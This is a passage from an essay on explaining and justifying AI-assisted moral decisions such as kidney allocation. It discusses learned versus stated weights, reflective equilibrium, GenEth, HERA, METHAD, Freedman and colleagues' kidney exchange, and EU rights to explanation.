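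Someone could reject premise 2 by claiming that right and wrong are whatever a society accepts. They would then have to say that slavery was right wherever people accepted it. A more plausible version says that right and wrong are what people would accept if they knew the facts and had thought the matter through, but a survey of quick choices doesn't measure that. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, note, for example, that most people have no idea how much pain and inconvenience dialysis involves, or how long someone can live on it.

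Premise 3 still allows the hospital's best reply, which is to defend the decision by how it was made. Babic and colleagues accept that this can work. They say that if a coin flip had determined everyone's place in a queue, one could argue that the result was justifiable even if it was racially unequal. Similarly, if a community has had a fair say in setting the weights, that is a reason to follow them, even though it isn't about either patient.

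This reply depends on much more than accuracy. The participants would have to know that they were making policy, the people affected would need a voice, and some considerations, such as race, would have to be excluded whatever the participants wanted. The model does need to be accurate, just as an election needs a correct count, but an election can be unfair even when the votes are counted correctly.

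The argument therefore succeeds if it concludes only that an accurate account of how people judge does not by itself justify a decision. People's judgments can still be evidence about normative reasons. If people who disagree about much else all think a patient's dependents matter, that is some reason to believe that dependents do matter. The evidence is weaker when informed groups disagree. Awad and colleagues describe a German commission, set up in 2016, that prohibited self-driving cars from using victims' ages to decide whom to save, although the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old. The survey shows that the commission departed from public opinion, but it does not show which of them was right.

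### Do people know their own reasons?

The hospital might hope to keep out unwanted influences by asking people for their reasons and using only those. How well those reasons would describe people's judgments depends on whether people know what influences their judgments.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) doubted that people can accurately report why they respond as they do, citing evidence that people are sometimes unaware of an influence or of its effect on their response. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes a later experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly switched the photographs and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

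*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called the 1977 review selective and argued that its evidence could reflect participants responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. It also objected to Nisbett and Wilson treating it as a sign of poor self-knowledge when observers explained a choice the same way as the person who made it. That person can reach the correct explanation by introspection while an observer reaches it by inference.

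Morris and colleagues, whose participants chose between homes or films, used a fairer version of this test because they checked how accurate each account was. The choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in their fitted weights as paid observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation between reported and fitted weights for homes. Their average prediction was 0.44, but the actual correlations were 0.80 and 0.86. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, reports a lower typical range of 0.40 to 0.70 in previous research.

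However, participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and those who described themselves as introspective were no more accurate than the others. A hospital therefore couldn't identify the accurate participants by asking how well they know themselves.

### Judgments without reasons

Evidence about moral judgments in particular comes mostly from research on *moral dumbfounding*, in which people maintain a moral judgment without being able to give a reason for it. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes the original experiment, by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two co-researchers. Students at the University of Virginia judged Heinz's theft of the drug, a case of incest between a brother and sister, and a case of cannibalism. The researchers also asked them to drink juice that had been in contact with a sterilised cockroach, and to sign away their souls.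 The researchers predicted that students would weigh the considerations for and against Heinz's theft, but firmly reject everything else without being able to say why.

Many psychologists took the results to show that moral judgments rest on intuition and that the reasons come afterwards. But according to *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the study had only 30 participants, never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and was the only evidence of dumbfounding for almost two decades. Edward Royzman and colleagues then found that people readily endorsed suggested reasons, such as possible harm. When they excluded everyone who did so, dumbfounding almost disappeared.

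But endorsing a reason someone offers you doesn't show that it was your reason. McHugh and colleagues report that about half of the people excluded by Royzman's criteria should have been kept, and that dumbfounding persisted under criteria with an error rate below 10 per cent. Their 2023 study looked for dumbfounding in samples from China and India and in one drawn mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. After reading counterarguments, participants could say that the act wasn't wrong, that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or that it was wrong and they had a reason.

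About half of the 42 Chinese participants who judged all four scenarios, and about half of the 181 Indian participants, admitted at least once that they had no reason for their judgment. For single scenarios, the share ranged from 9 to 38 per cent across the samples. In every scenario, more people said they had a reason than admitted having none. Dumbfounding also occurred outside taboos. In the Indian sample, 26 per cent could not say why it was wrong to push someone in front of a trolley to save five people, compared with 18 per cent for incest.

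These figures don't tell us how often people make up reasons afterwards, because some who give a reason may have just invented it and some who can't may have forgotten one they once knew. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* proposes that people learn to class taboo acts as wrong without ever discussing them, which leaves them with little to say when challenged. If so, people should find it easier to explain their choices about who gets a kidney, since age, need and family are ordinary topics of conversation. Their reasoning may also be less biased, because survey participants have no personal stake in which stranger gets a kidney. Most evidence of people bending their reasoning towards a favoured conclusion concerns judgments about themselves, according to the review *Moral judgment as information processing*. But the review adds that moral judgments can bias later reasoning even when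 people have nothing to gain.

### What people do or what they say

When people's choices conflict with what they say should count, designers have to decide which to follow. For example, a hypothetical participant's choices might imply a weight of −0.4 on a past conviction, even though the participant says that convictions shouldn't count at all.

If the designers follow the participant's choices, the model predicts that the participant will pick C over D with probability 0.60. This describes the participant correctly, but it gives D a reason that the participant rejects. If the designers follow the participant's statement, they set the weight to zero and the probability becomes 0.50. The participant would then defend the explanation D gets, but that explanation no longer describes how the participant chooses. It may also omit considerations that the participant uses and would defend, but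 did not think to mention.

How serious this is depends on what the model is for. A psychologist who wants to understand people needs the −0.4. The hospital has no obligation to reproduce an influence that everyone would disown. A consideration can be good even if somebody thought of it only after choosing, so the hospital can use the zero, provided that the system actually calculates with it and staff don't present the result as a description of how people judge.

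But the participant's statement isn't automatically right either. People can sincerely state principles they have never tested on a case, and a choice that conflicts with a principle may point to something the principle leaves out. When the two conflict, the designers need to re-examine at least one of them.

### Should an AI have to meet a higher standard than people?

If people often can't say what really led them to a decision, it may seem unfair to demand more from a machine. John Zerilli and colleagues, and separately Cameron Buckner, have argued along these lines, and Peters calls this the *equal opacity argument*. On this argument, a doctor's brain is as much a black box as a neural network, and we accept the doctor's reasons even though they may be rationalisations, so an AI should only have to give the same kind of reasons. Zerilli proposes as a standard that an AI's explanations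 should let people predict its outputs at least as well as human explanations let them predict human decisions.

Peters replies that people who give a reason for a decision also commit themselves to deciding consistently with it later. Suppose a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with even less experience, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. People learn to avoid such criticism by making their later decisions match their stated reasons. So even if the recruiter was wrong about why she rejected the first applicant, experience may determine her decision about the next one. Peters calls this the *regulative* function of giving reasons.

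He draws support from the same line of research that Buckner uses against people. In follow-up studies, participants who had explained why they chose a face they had not actually chosen tended to pick that face when they saw the pair again. In another study, researchers misled people about which political view they had expressed. Many then defended the opposite view, and the shift in their views was still detectable a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

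The usual setup for explaining a black box has no such feedback. If a network predicts reoffending from ethnicity and a separate explanation program wrongly attributes the prediction to age, giving that explanation doesn't make the network start using age. The explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices. Peters worries that people will trust such explanations because they are used to dealing with people who hold themselves to the reasons they give.

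Peters also argues that judgments people cannot explain can still have a sound origin. A doctor may no longer remember why she is confident about a treatment, but her intuition may come from training in which she learned explicit reasons and practised applying them. He admits that people absorb prejudices in the same way.

He claims only that human decisions can be easier to anticipate than a black box's, and his argument shows that. He knows of no study that directly compares how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. Part of his evidence that people usually live up to their stated reasons is that others seldom accuse them of inconsistency, but a patient's family sees only one decision and could hardly notice an inconsistency. This self-regulation also comes too late for a patient who has already lost the kidney. And in the choice blindness studies, people came to stick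 to reasons that were false from the start, so consistency is no sign that the reasons are good.

Peters limits his argument to single black-box systems with separate explainers. The argument doesn't count against an interpretable model, which has no gap between explanation and decision for regulation to close. If staff tell A's family that a dependent counts 0.5, a dependent will count 0.5 for the next patient too, unless somebody changes the weight. The hospital can itself commit to this consistency by publishing the weights and announcing any changes. In this respect, an interpretable model could bind the hospital more tightly than a doctor's stated reasons bind the doctor.

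### Justification instead of explanation

Babic and colleagues agree that post-hoc explanations of black boxes fail to reveal what drove a decision, but they draw a more radical conclusion. They think people affected by a decision mainly need a justification, and that patients should have a right to one rather than to an explanation. In their view, we can trust a reliable system that is justifiable even if nobody understands it.

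They argue first that trust doesn't require understanding. Doctors have used paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works, because it has been tested in trials and approved by regulators. They also argue that understanding isn't enough for trust. They imagine a simple, transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating organs that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this system would trust it less.

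Babic and colleagues model justification on the appeal court. An American appellate judge reviews whether the trial judge's stated reasons are legally sound, and doesn't try to discover the trial judge's private motives. In the same way, a hospital that places a patient low in the queue for a kidney should justify that decision by citing considerations such as need, the likelihood of success, and a commitment never to use race. Babic and colleagues think people should provide this justification. They doubt that a machine can decide which moral principles to adopt, because facts about what people believe don't settle that question.

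Babic and colleagues are right that D needs a justification, but their own examples suggest that the justification often depends on an explanation. The sports car rule is easy to reject because the system is transparent. If a black box used the same rule, the hospital could sincerely justify each decision by need and likely success and never discover the rule. They also concede, in a footnote, that an appeal court would care about evidence that the trial judge took a bribe.

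Another of their examples concerns a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. They say this might not undermine the rule if the White patients really are sicker, but that it well might if the hospital's measure misses sickness in Black patients. To find out which is true, someone has to examine how the system measures sickness.

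Good considerations can also point both ways. In the first kidney example, the hospital could cite the extra years to justify giving the kidney to A, or the dependents to justify giving it to B. If it writes its justification after seeing the result, it can defend almost any sequence of decisions, including one that favours friends of the staff. Babic and colleagues would check for this by looking at the pattern of outcomes, which helps once there are many decisions. An interpretable model fixes in advance how much each consideration counts, so the hospital can't change its standards from one patient to the next.

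Babic and colleagues still favour interpretable models where developers can build them. They mainly doubt that these models can replace large models trained on text, images or health records. An interpretable model gives the hospital an explanation, but the hospital still needs to justify the model's weights.

### Revising a model until it can be defended

Awad and colleagues propose a way to work on this problem that starts from *reflective equilibrium*, a method in moral philosophy that John Rawls made popular. A person compares general principles with judgments about particular cases. When two of them conflict, the person changes or gives up one, without automatically favoring principles or judgments, and continues until they all fit together.

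Their computational version runs in a loop:

1. Researchers write moral principles as logic, formulas or code.
2. They measure the intuitions of representative samples of experts and the public.
3. They compare the two on test cases, which can be real, simulated or deliberately extreme, using a measure such as accuracy or bias.
4. Where they find a conflict, they change the principle or set aside the intuition after collective reflection, and test again.

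Awad and colleagues describe a method for allocating kidneys in which researchers ask the public which features are morally relevant, learn weights from choices between patients, and then adjust the model towards what unbiased participants would choose. They also imagine an algorithm that gives priority to patients in better general health. It would disadvantage poorer patients, who more often have other illnesses, though it might seem reasonable at first.

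They give no numerical example, but an invented one can show how a learned weight might change. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.2 per life-year gained and 0.6 for good general health, and the hospital holds the principle that poverty should not lower anyone's chances. The test case compares a wealthier patient in good health with a poorer patient who has a second illness.

| | Wealthier patient's score | Poorer patient's score | Probability of choosing the wealthier patient |
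|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights, both gain 8 years | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 |
| Weight on health set to zero | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| Same weights, but the poorer patient gains only 6 years | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| Weight on life-years also halved | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

The first row conflicts with the principle. The researchers ask participants why health mattered to them, and most say that healthier patients benefit more from a transplant. But the life-years already include that benefit, so the model counts it twice. The participants agree to set the weight on health to zero, and the two patients tie.

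The third row tests the revised model on a patient whose illness does shorten the benefit. Poverty now lowers this patient's chances by reducing the life-years gained. Halving the weight on life-years would reduce this effect but not remove it, and would also make one dependent worth five years instead of two and a half. Participants responded to the first conflict by changing a weight. If they find halving this one unacceptable, they might keep it at 0.2 and instead narrow the principle to say that poverty must not count beyond its effect on how much a patient would benefit.

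It is safer to remove the influence of health by fitting the model with health included and then setting its weight to zero than by deleting health and fitting the model again. If health and life-years were positively correlated in the survey, refitting without health would probably increase the weight on life-years, and part of the rejected influence would return.

After this process, the hospital can explain more to a patient who loses, including what people originally chose, which influence it removed and why, and which objection it considered but didn't accept. But it can no longer test the model by its accuracy on the original choices, because it deliberately changed the model to depart from some of them.

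A group with consistent prejudices could bring its principles and judgments into perfect agreement and still be wrong. Checking for conflicts with outsiders' judgments and with scientific knowledge makes this less likely. Whoever decides who counts as an "unbiased" participant can also steer the result. Awad and colleagues suggest turning to voting theory and public deliberation when people disagree about whether a system's behaviour is acceptable. Babic and colleagues also say that using public preferences requires reflective equilibrium, so the two teams disagree less about the method than about how much of it to express in code.

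### Starting from principles

Other researchers begin with principles instead of learned weights. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who also co-wrote *Computational ethics*, built a program called GenEth. It describes each option by how strongly that option satisfies or violates certain duties. Ethicists say which option is right in cases where they agree, and the program searches for a general rule that fits all their answers.

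For kidneys, such a rule might put one patient before another if choosing them scores at least one point higher on protecting dependents and at most one point lower on extending life. The explanation to A's family would be that B's dependents need her and that A's advantage in years is too small to outweigh this. With a weighted sum, enough dependents can outweigh any number of years, but under this clause, no number of dependents gives B priority once A's advantage in extending life exceeds one point.

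HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is a program that takes its principles from moral philosophy. Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel developed it for robots. A person gives it a model of the situation that includes the possible actions, what each would cause, what the agent intends, and how good or bad each result is. HERA then checks whether an action satisfies a principle written in logic.

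Suppose a doctor considers hastening a dying patient's death so that the patient's kidneys can save two people. A utilitarian principle permits this if the two lives outweigh what the dying patient loses. The principle of double effect forbids it, because it rules out using a harm as the means to a good result. An explanation based on double effect would be that the act is wrong because the patient's death is the means of saving the others. D would recognise this as the right kind of answer, since it gives a reason against the act rather than a fact about public opinion.

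Whether the answer is good depends on the principle, which HERA's users have to choose. GenEth gets its rules from ethicists' judgments, so it is also a model of moral judgment, but of experts' judgment rather than the public's. Premise 2 still applies, because ethicists can also be wrong. Using only cases on which ethicists agree makes the rules less arbitrary, but the rules may then be least reliable where guidance is most needed, such as on the question of how many years of life a dependent is worth.

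Principles and learned weights can also be combined. In one of Awad and colleagues' suggestions for kidney exchange, the main goal, set by a principle, is to give kidneys to as many patients as possible. Often several ways of matching donors and patients achieve the same maximum, and the hospital then uses weights learned from the public to choose between them. The objection is weakest here, because the most important normative reason favours each of these solutions equally and the hospital has to choose somehow. The hospital would still have to exclude some tie-breakers in advance. C and D are tied on everything except the burglary, so using a learned weight on convictions would again lead the hospital to choose C over D.

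## How could a person and an AI share a moral decision?

A hospital that uses learned weights only to choose between equally good solutions already divides the work between people and software. People set the goal, and the software finds the solutions that achieve it and picks one. Most of the kidney interviewees wanted significant human oversight, which can take several forms. People may set the AI's weights in advance, or decide each case after reading its advice. The AI may also warn them when a decision departs from their earlier ones, or hand over the cases it can't settle.

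| Division of the work | What the explanation must contain | Who answers for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People set the weights and the AI applies them | The facts entered, the weights, who adopted them, and what change would have reversed the result | The body that adopted the weights, and staff for the facts they entered |
| The AI advises and a person decides | What counted for and against, how strongly the advice leans, and what the system ignores | The person who decides, if they could realistically have rejected the advice |
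| The AI compares a decision with the person's past judgments | The earlier cases, and the consideration that seems to count differently now | The person who decides |
| The AI hands over cases where its model is uncertain | Why the case is uncertain | The person who receives the case, and for all other cases whoever set the limit |

Patients and doctors need different explanations because they can do different things with them. When the AI applies fixed weights, the patient reads the explanation after the decision and needs it to appeal. When the AI advises a doctor, the doctor can still change the outcome, so the explanation has to come before the decision and mention what the system doesn't consider.

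### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) built a system that applies weights people have set. A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Two pairs can swap if each donor's kidney suits the other patient, and three or four pairs can swap in a ring. Surgeons perform all the transplants at the same time so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Many pairs produce far too many combinations for a committee to search.

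Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people online what a policy for allocating kidneys should and should not take into account. Respondents most often said age should count (80 responses), followed by health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use (53) and general health (44). The survey had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count. Dependents came fourth (18), and the researchers left them out.

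Another 289 people then chose between patients in all 28 pairings of eight profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. A Bradley-Terry model turned the choices into scores. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy scored 1. The 30-year-old who rarely drank but had skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, and the one who drank heavily but was otherwise healthy scored 0.103. The 70-year-old who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy scored 0.070, and the one who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission scored 0.003.

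The algorithm uses these scores in two steps:

1. It finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, Q, treating all patients alike.
2. It searches again, considering only solutions that help at least Q patients, and picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

Suppose the first pair can swap with either the second or the third, but the second and third can't swap with each other. Two patients get a kidney either way. If the second patient is a 30-year-old heavy drinker and the third is a 70-year-old who rarely drank, both otherwise healthy, the second gets a kidney because their score of 0.103 is higher than the third's 0.070. Staff can tell the third patient that no solution would have helped more than two people, and that survey participants ranked the other patient higher. The scores can never lead the algorithm to choose a solution that helps fewer people.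 Participants had not compared one patient with two, so Freedman and colleagues thought it inappropriate to use the scores that way.

They simulated five years of daily matching twenty times, with and without the scores. In both versions, about 61.7 per cent of pairs found a match. Every profile had roughly the same chance without the scores, but with them the highest-ranked patients found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked.

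Almost all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Patients with type O can accept kidneys only from type O donors, and kidneys from type AB donors can go only to type AB patients. Other pairs found a match at about the same high rate as before. Using the scores only to break ties is therefore more harmful than it sounds, since a low score mainly hurts people whose blood type already makes a match difficult.

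When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, the results barely changed. An explanation should therefore report the ranking and not suggest that one patient counted ten times as much as another. For the same reason, a patient who wants to contest the decision has to challenge the ranking.

The paper also prints a second set of scores, in which each drawback multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor. Both sets rank all eight profiles the same way once some misplaced scores in the second set are moved to the correct rows. As printed, the second set appears to rank the young heavy drinker above the young patient with cancer, but its scores multiply correctly only if some of them are in the wrong rows.

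Freedman and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange. A real system would need to consider more than two ages and include expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission, as well as input from patients, donors and surgeons. A 2020 follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, accounted for differences between people's preferences with a model that economists had developed to study car sales. It also used survey data and a simulated exchange. No real exchange appears to have adopted either approach.

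### Advice on whether to treat

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presents METHAD, an algorithm that advises for or against a treatment and leaves the decision to people. It is based on the four principles of medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed in 1979: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's autonomy, and justice.

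METHAD is a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a graph of linked considerations. It has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes hold facts that staff or the patient enter, such as how much longer the patient might live with the treatment. Others stand for principles, and one holds the recommendation. Every connection has a positive or negative weight. At each step, a node adds up the values of the nodes that point to it, multiplied by the weights of the connections, and an S-shaped function S turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

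new value = S(sum of weight × incoming value)

The map repeats this step until the values settle. A recommendation of 0 is strongly against the treatment and 1 is strongly in favour. Meier and colleagues count 0.5 or higher as approval.

In a simplified example with invented weights, suppose an adult who fully understands the situation refuses a life-saving treatment. Their age and mental capacity add up to 3 at the node for respecting the refusal, which the logistic function turns into 0.95. The node for the medical benefit has a value of 0.9. If benefit has a weight of 3 on the recommendation and the refusal a weight of −4, the total is 2.7 − 3.8 = −1.1, which the logistic function turns into a recommendation of 0.25, against treatment. If the refusal had a weight of only −2, the recommendation would be 0.69, in favour of treating the patient against their will.

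Meier and colleagues set the weights with a *genetic algorithm*, which starts with random sets of weights, keeps those that come closest to the desired recommendations, and recombines them with occasional random changes. The desired recommendations came from 69 cases in published collections on medical ethics. Where a book gave no solution, the team's ethicists supplied the one that a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach, so METHAD models how ethicists judge.

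The map's answers matched the ethicists' on 92 per cent of the training cases and 75 per cent of the test cases, or about 17 of the 23 cases in each test. In testing, they matched on 92 per cent of cases where a patient refused treatment, 60 per cent where someone requested futile treatment or doctors provided it, and 27 per cent in mental health, a category with only three cases. Meier and colleagues don't report how often a fixed answer such as "always treat" would have matched the ethicists', so it is hard to tell how much the map had learned.

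They also report that METHAD initially favoured treatment much too strongly for competent patients who had refused it, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who reject blood transfusions. Its recommendations for these patients were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists', an error that matters more than the averages. In many training cases, treatment had gone together with a large benefit and few side effects, and the algorithm had not learned that a refusal could override these. The team reduced the error by adding altered cases in which autonomy was decisive.

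Most ethicists think a competent refusal should stand even if the patient will die, so this was not a borderline case. More training cases make the mistake less likely, but a separate rule that checks for a competent refusal before the map runs would prevent it. Meier and colleagues rejected purely rule-based systems because real cases involve many interacting factors, but adding one rule to the map would not conflict with that reasoning.

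A user can also watch a recommendation develop on a graph. For the competent patient who refuses, the curve first rises sharply because of the medical benefit and then falls. The fall presumably comes later because information about the refusal takes more steps to reach the final node, so an explanation shouldn't present the curve as deliberation, even though it looks like someone having second thoughts.

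METHAD leaves out the fourth principle, justice, because people disagree about how to distribute medical resources fairly. It considers one patient at a time, so it could assess whether a transplant would be right for A but not whether A or B should get the kidney. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, adds that its central concepts are poorly defined. METHAD may show that autonomy was decisive without specifying what "autonomy" means in the case, and users from different cultures may understand it differently. The map is readable in that every node has a name, but two readers can still infer different reasons from it. Hildt also finds the cut-off of 0.5 arbitrary.

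This system, too, seems to have remained a demonstration. On the project's website, *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues list 26 publications that comment on it. They suggest using such a tool for teaching or informal guidance but mention no clinical trial. Meier and Hein (2023) presented the system again at a conference, in *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*. Aurelia Sauerbrei and two co-authors saw no need for it and titled their reply, listed on PhilArchive, "A Technically Sweet Solution to a Non-Problem".

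Researchers still develop such maps for diagnosis. *A human-centric fuzzy decision support system for medical diagnosis* (Zakaria, 2026) proposes one that adjusts its weights to new data but also gives experts an explicit way to correct them. An ethics advisor could allow the same kind of correction, so that a committee that thought the weight on refusals was too small could change it directly.

### Finding the point of disagreement

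When a doctor disagrees with an advisory system, a readable model can help the doctor find exactly where they differ. Suppose that, in the first kidney example, someone has entered both of B's nephews as dependents. With the same weights, the system favours B by 2.2 to 2.0, but the doctor would choose A.

Staff vary the case and compare the answers:

| B's family | System | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
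| No nephews | A | A |
| Nephews aged nine and eleven | B | B |
| Nephews aged nine and nineteen, the elder with a part-time job | B | A |

The first row shows that the doctor and the system both favour A when only the years count. In the second, both give two young dependents more weight than A's four extra years. They disagree only about the elder nephew, whom the doctor doesn't regard as a dependent. If staff enter one dependent instead of two, the system favours A as well.

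So the doctor doesn't dispute the weights here. The hospital has to decide whether a nineteen-year-old with a part-time job counts as a dependent, and apply the answer to every patient. If the doctor had also chosen A in the second row, the disagreement would have been about the weights. Assuming the doctor gives a life-year the same weight as the system does, a dependent would then be worth less than two years of life to the doctor, compared with two and a half in the system.

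The doctor's answers to such close cases could also change from day to day, so staff should repeat the questions before concluding that they have found a real difference. The method can't reveal a reason unrelated to the facts they varied, such as the doctor having known A for years.

### Flagging a departure and handing over a case

If the hospital has fitted a model to the doctor's past choices, it can compare new decisions with those choices. Suppose the model gives a 95 per cent probability that the doctor will choose a patient with two young children, but the doctor chooses the other patient. The system could show the most similar earlier cases and highlight that children seem to count for less this time. The doctor may then notice an oversight, or explain that the children's other parent can care for them.

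The comparison can't show which judgment is better. A doctor may have had good reason to abandon an old habit that the system still recommends. The system should therefore ask about the difference without correcting the decision. It should do so only when its model is confident, because people often vary on close cases anyway and warnings about them would mostly be a nuisance.

Close cases are better suited to a handover. The hospital might send a committee every pair whose scores differ by less than 0.5, where the model gives the higher-scoring patient a probability below 0.62. A and B differ by 0.2, so the committee would decide. The explanation would show the members that A's extra years and B's dependents nearly balance, which is more useful than a message saying only that the system is uncertain.

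Hildt describes a British tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in adults that works in a similar way. It combines a decision tree learned from patient data with rules based on medical expertise. If both give the same clear answer, a junior clinician or specialist nurse can conclude the consultation. If they disagree, or if the rules find signs of several conditions, the patient sees a senior psychiatrist. In tests at a clinic, the tool's accuracy was 95 and 93.6 per cent. Moral decisions have no agreed answers to test against, so a hospital would have to choose its limit in another way, such as by measuring how often committee members disagree at different score differences.

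A model can also be confident and wrong. If somebody enters three dependents for B when she has none, the scores won't be close and nobody will look at the case. The hospital should therefore also send the committee a random sample of the cases that its limit doesn't catch.

### Who answers for the decision?

When software applies fixed weights, everyone involved can shift responsibility to someone else. Staff can say the algorithm chose, its developers can say they used the public's weights, and survey participants can say they only answered questions about imaginary patients. Freedman and colleagues paid each participant in the second survey one dollar, and it would be absurd to hold those participants responsible for a death. The body that adopts the weights has to answer for them, so the explanation should name it.

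Hildt reports the view that it would be unfair to hold doctors morally or legally accountable for harm that results from relying on a black box whose advice they can't assess. She also describes the worry that doctors will follow such a system's output to protect themselves from lawsuits. The system would then in effect be making decisions that are formally the doctor's. Advice from a machine can carry extra weight even without this pressure. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues found that clinicians gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to another clinician's.

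A readable explanation removes one excuse for following bad advice, but doctors still need time to read it and the authority to disagree. If the hospital requires doctors to justify a decision only when they reject the advice, agreeing is less work, which can also influence their choice. Asking for a brief reason either way would avoid this, and would later show whether the doctor had considered the patient or just accepted the recommendation.

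### Minimum levels of interpretability

How much of a system's reasoning people need to see may depend on what the system does. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2024), in *Minimum levels of interpretability for artificial moral agents*, propose a minimum for each kind of *artificial moral agent*, their term for an AI system that makes or contributes to moral decisions with some autonomy. They distinguish four levels, in order of how hard such systems are to build:

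1. a black box;
2. a black box with post-hoc explanations;
3. *algorithmic transparency*, a formal understanding of how the system learns, which they also use for guarantees about its behaviour;
4. *decomposability*, an intuitive step-by-step explanation of each major decision.

They would trust a black box in a narrow, well-defined task if its explanations or sequences of decisions stay consistent across important groups of people. Their final recommendations are stricter. People should be able to see more of a system's reasoning the more power it has and the more people might use it. Any single-purpose agent should come with guarantees about its behaviour, and a general-purpose agent should also explain the steps of each task. Where several groups of people are involved, each should get an explanation suited to it. Agents should not learn their morals entirely from data, because they may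 learn bad principles and then apply them in new situations.

This minimum may be too low for the kidney exchange. Freedman and colleagues' algorithm has a single purpose and guarantees that the scores never reduce the number of patients matched in a round. That would reassure a regulator, but a patient who lost the tie-break would still want to know why the other patient ranked higher. Rudin's rule would help this patient more, because it requires interpretable models wherever decisions deeply affect people's lives, regardless of how many tasks the system performs.

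Vijayaraghavan and Badea call their proposals general safety rules based on limited evidence, and expect the minimum levels of interpretability to change. They concede that the types of interpretability don't form a neat hierarchy. For large language models, whose behaviour nobody can yet prove much about, they would accept probabilistic guarantees or qualitative explanations, which may be post-hoc. They also warn that an explanation simple enough for everyone can become inaccurate without its readers noticing. They explicitly leave aside who is responsible for an agent's decisions, so a system could meet the minimum for its kind without settling that question.

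### What the law requires

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to some of this information. A person can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only listed uses, such as judging who is eligible for public healthcare services and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device falls outside Article 86, so a tool like METHAD might not be covered.

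According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the rest. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the original Act applied from 2 August 2026. But the right it grants depends on which systems count as high-risk, so it will probably be of little practical use before December 2027.

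The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22, which arose after a mobile phone operator in Austria refused someone a contract for ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

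A readable model of moral judgment could meet this standard easily. Staff could tell A's family how much the extra years and the dependents counted, and that A would have got the kidney if B had had one dependent. A plausible story that another program produced afterwards would be harder to defend, because the Court asks for the principles actually applied.

The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means. It may not apply if a doctor seriously considers the advice before deciding, though merely signing off on the advice may not be enough to exclude it. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders relied on it heavily. Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it fits shared decisions better.

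Neither law requires the hospital to show that an old conviction is a morally good reason to deny someone a kidney. The hospital could satisfy both laws by telling D that his burglary conviction from twenty years ago lowered his score and that he would have tied with C without it. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, may forbid particular considerations, but the right to an explanation only lets D find out which considerations the hospital used.

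## How do people respond to moral explanations from machines?

An explanation helps people contest a decision only if they weigh the reasons it gives. But "B has two boys to bring up" sounds like a good reason whether or not the decision was justified, so an explanation in familiar moral terms might instead make people more willing to accept whatever the system recommends.

### What people expect

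Cousins and colleagues base their claim that people expect an AI to justify its moral decisions on two experiments in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021). In each, 200 people read about bail decisions in cases based on real defendants in Florida and their COMPAS scores. An AI or a human gave advice in one experiment and made the decision in the other. Participants responded to statements about eight kinds of responsibility, including that the agent "should justify their advice". They expected both humans and AI to give a justification. They also blamed the two to a similar degree, but held humans more responsible for carrying out and overseeing the task.

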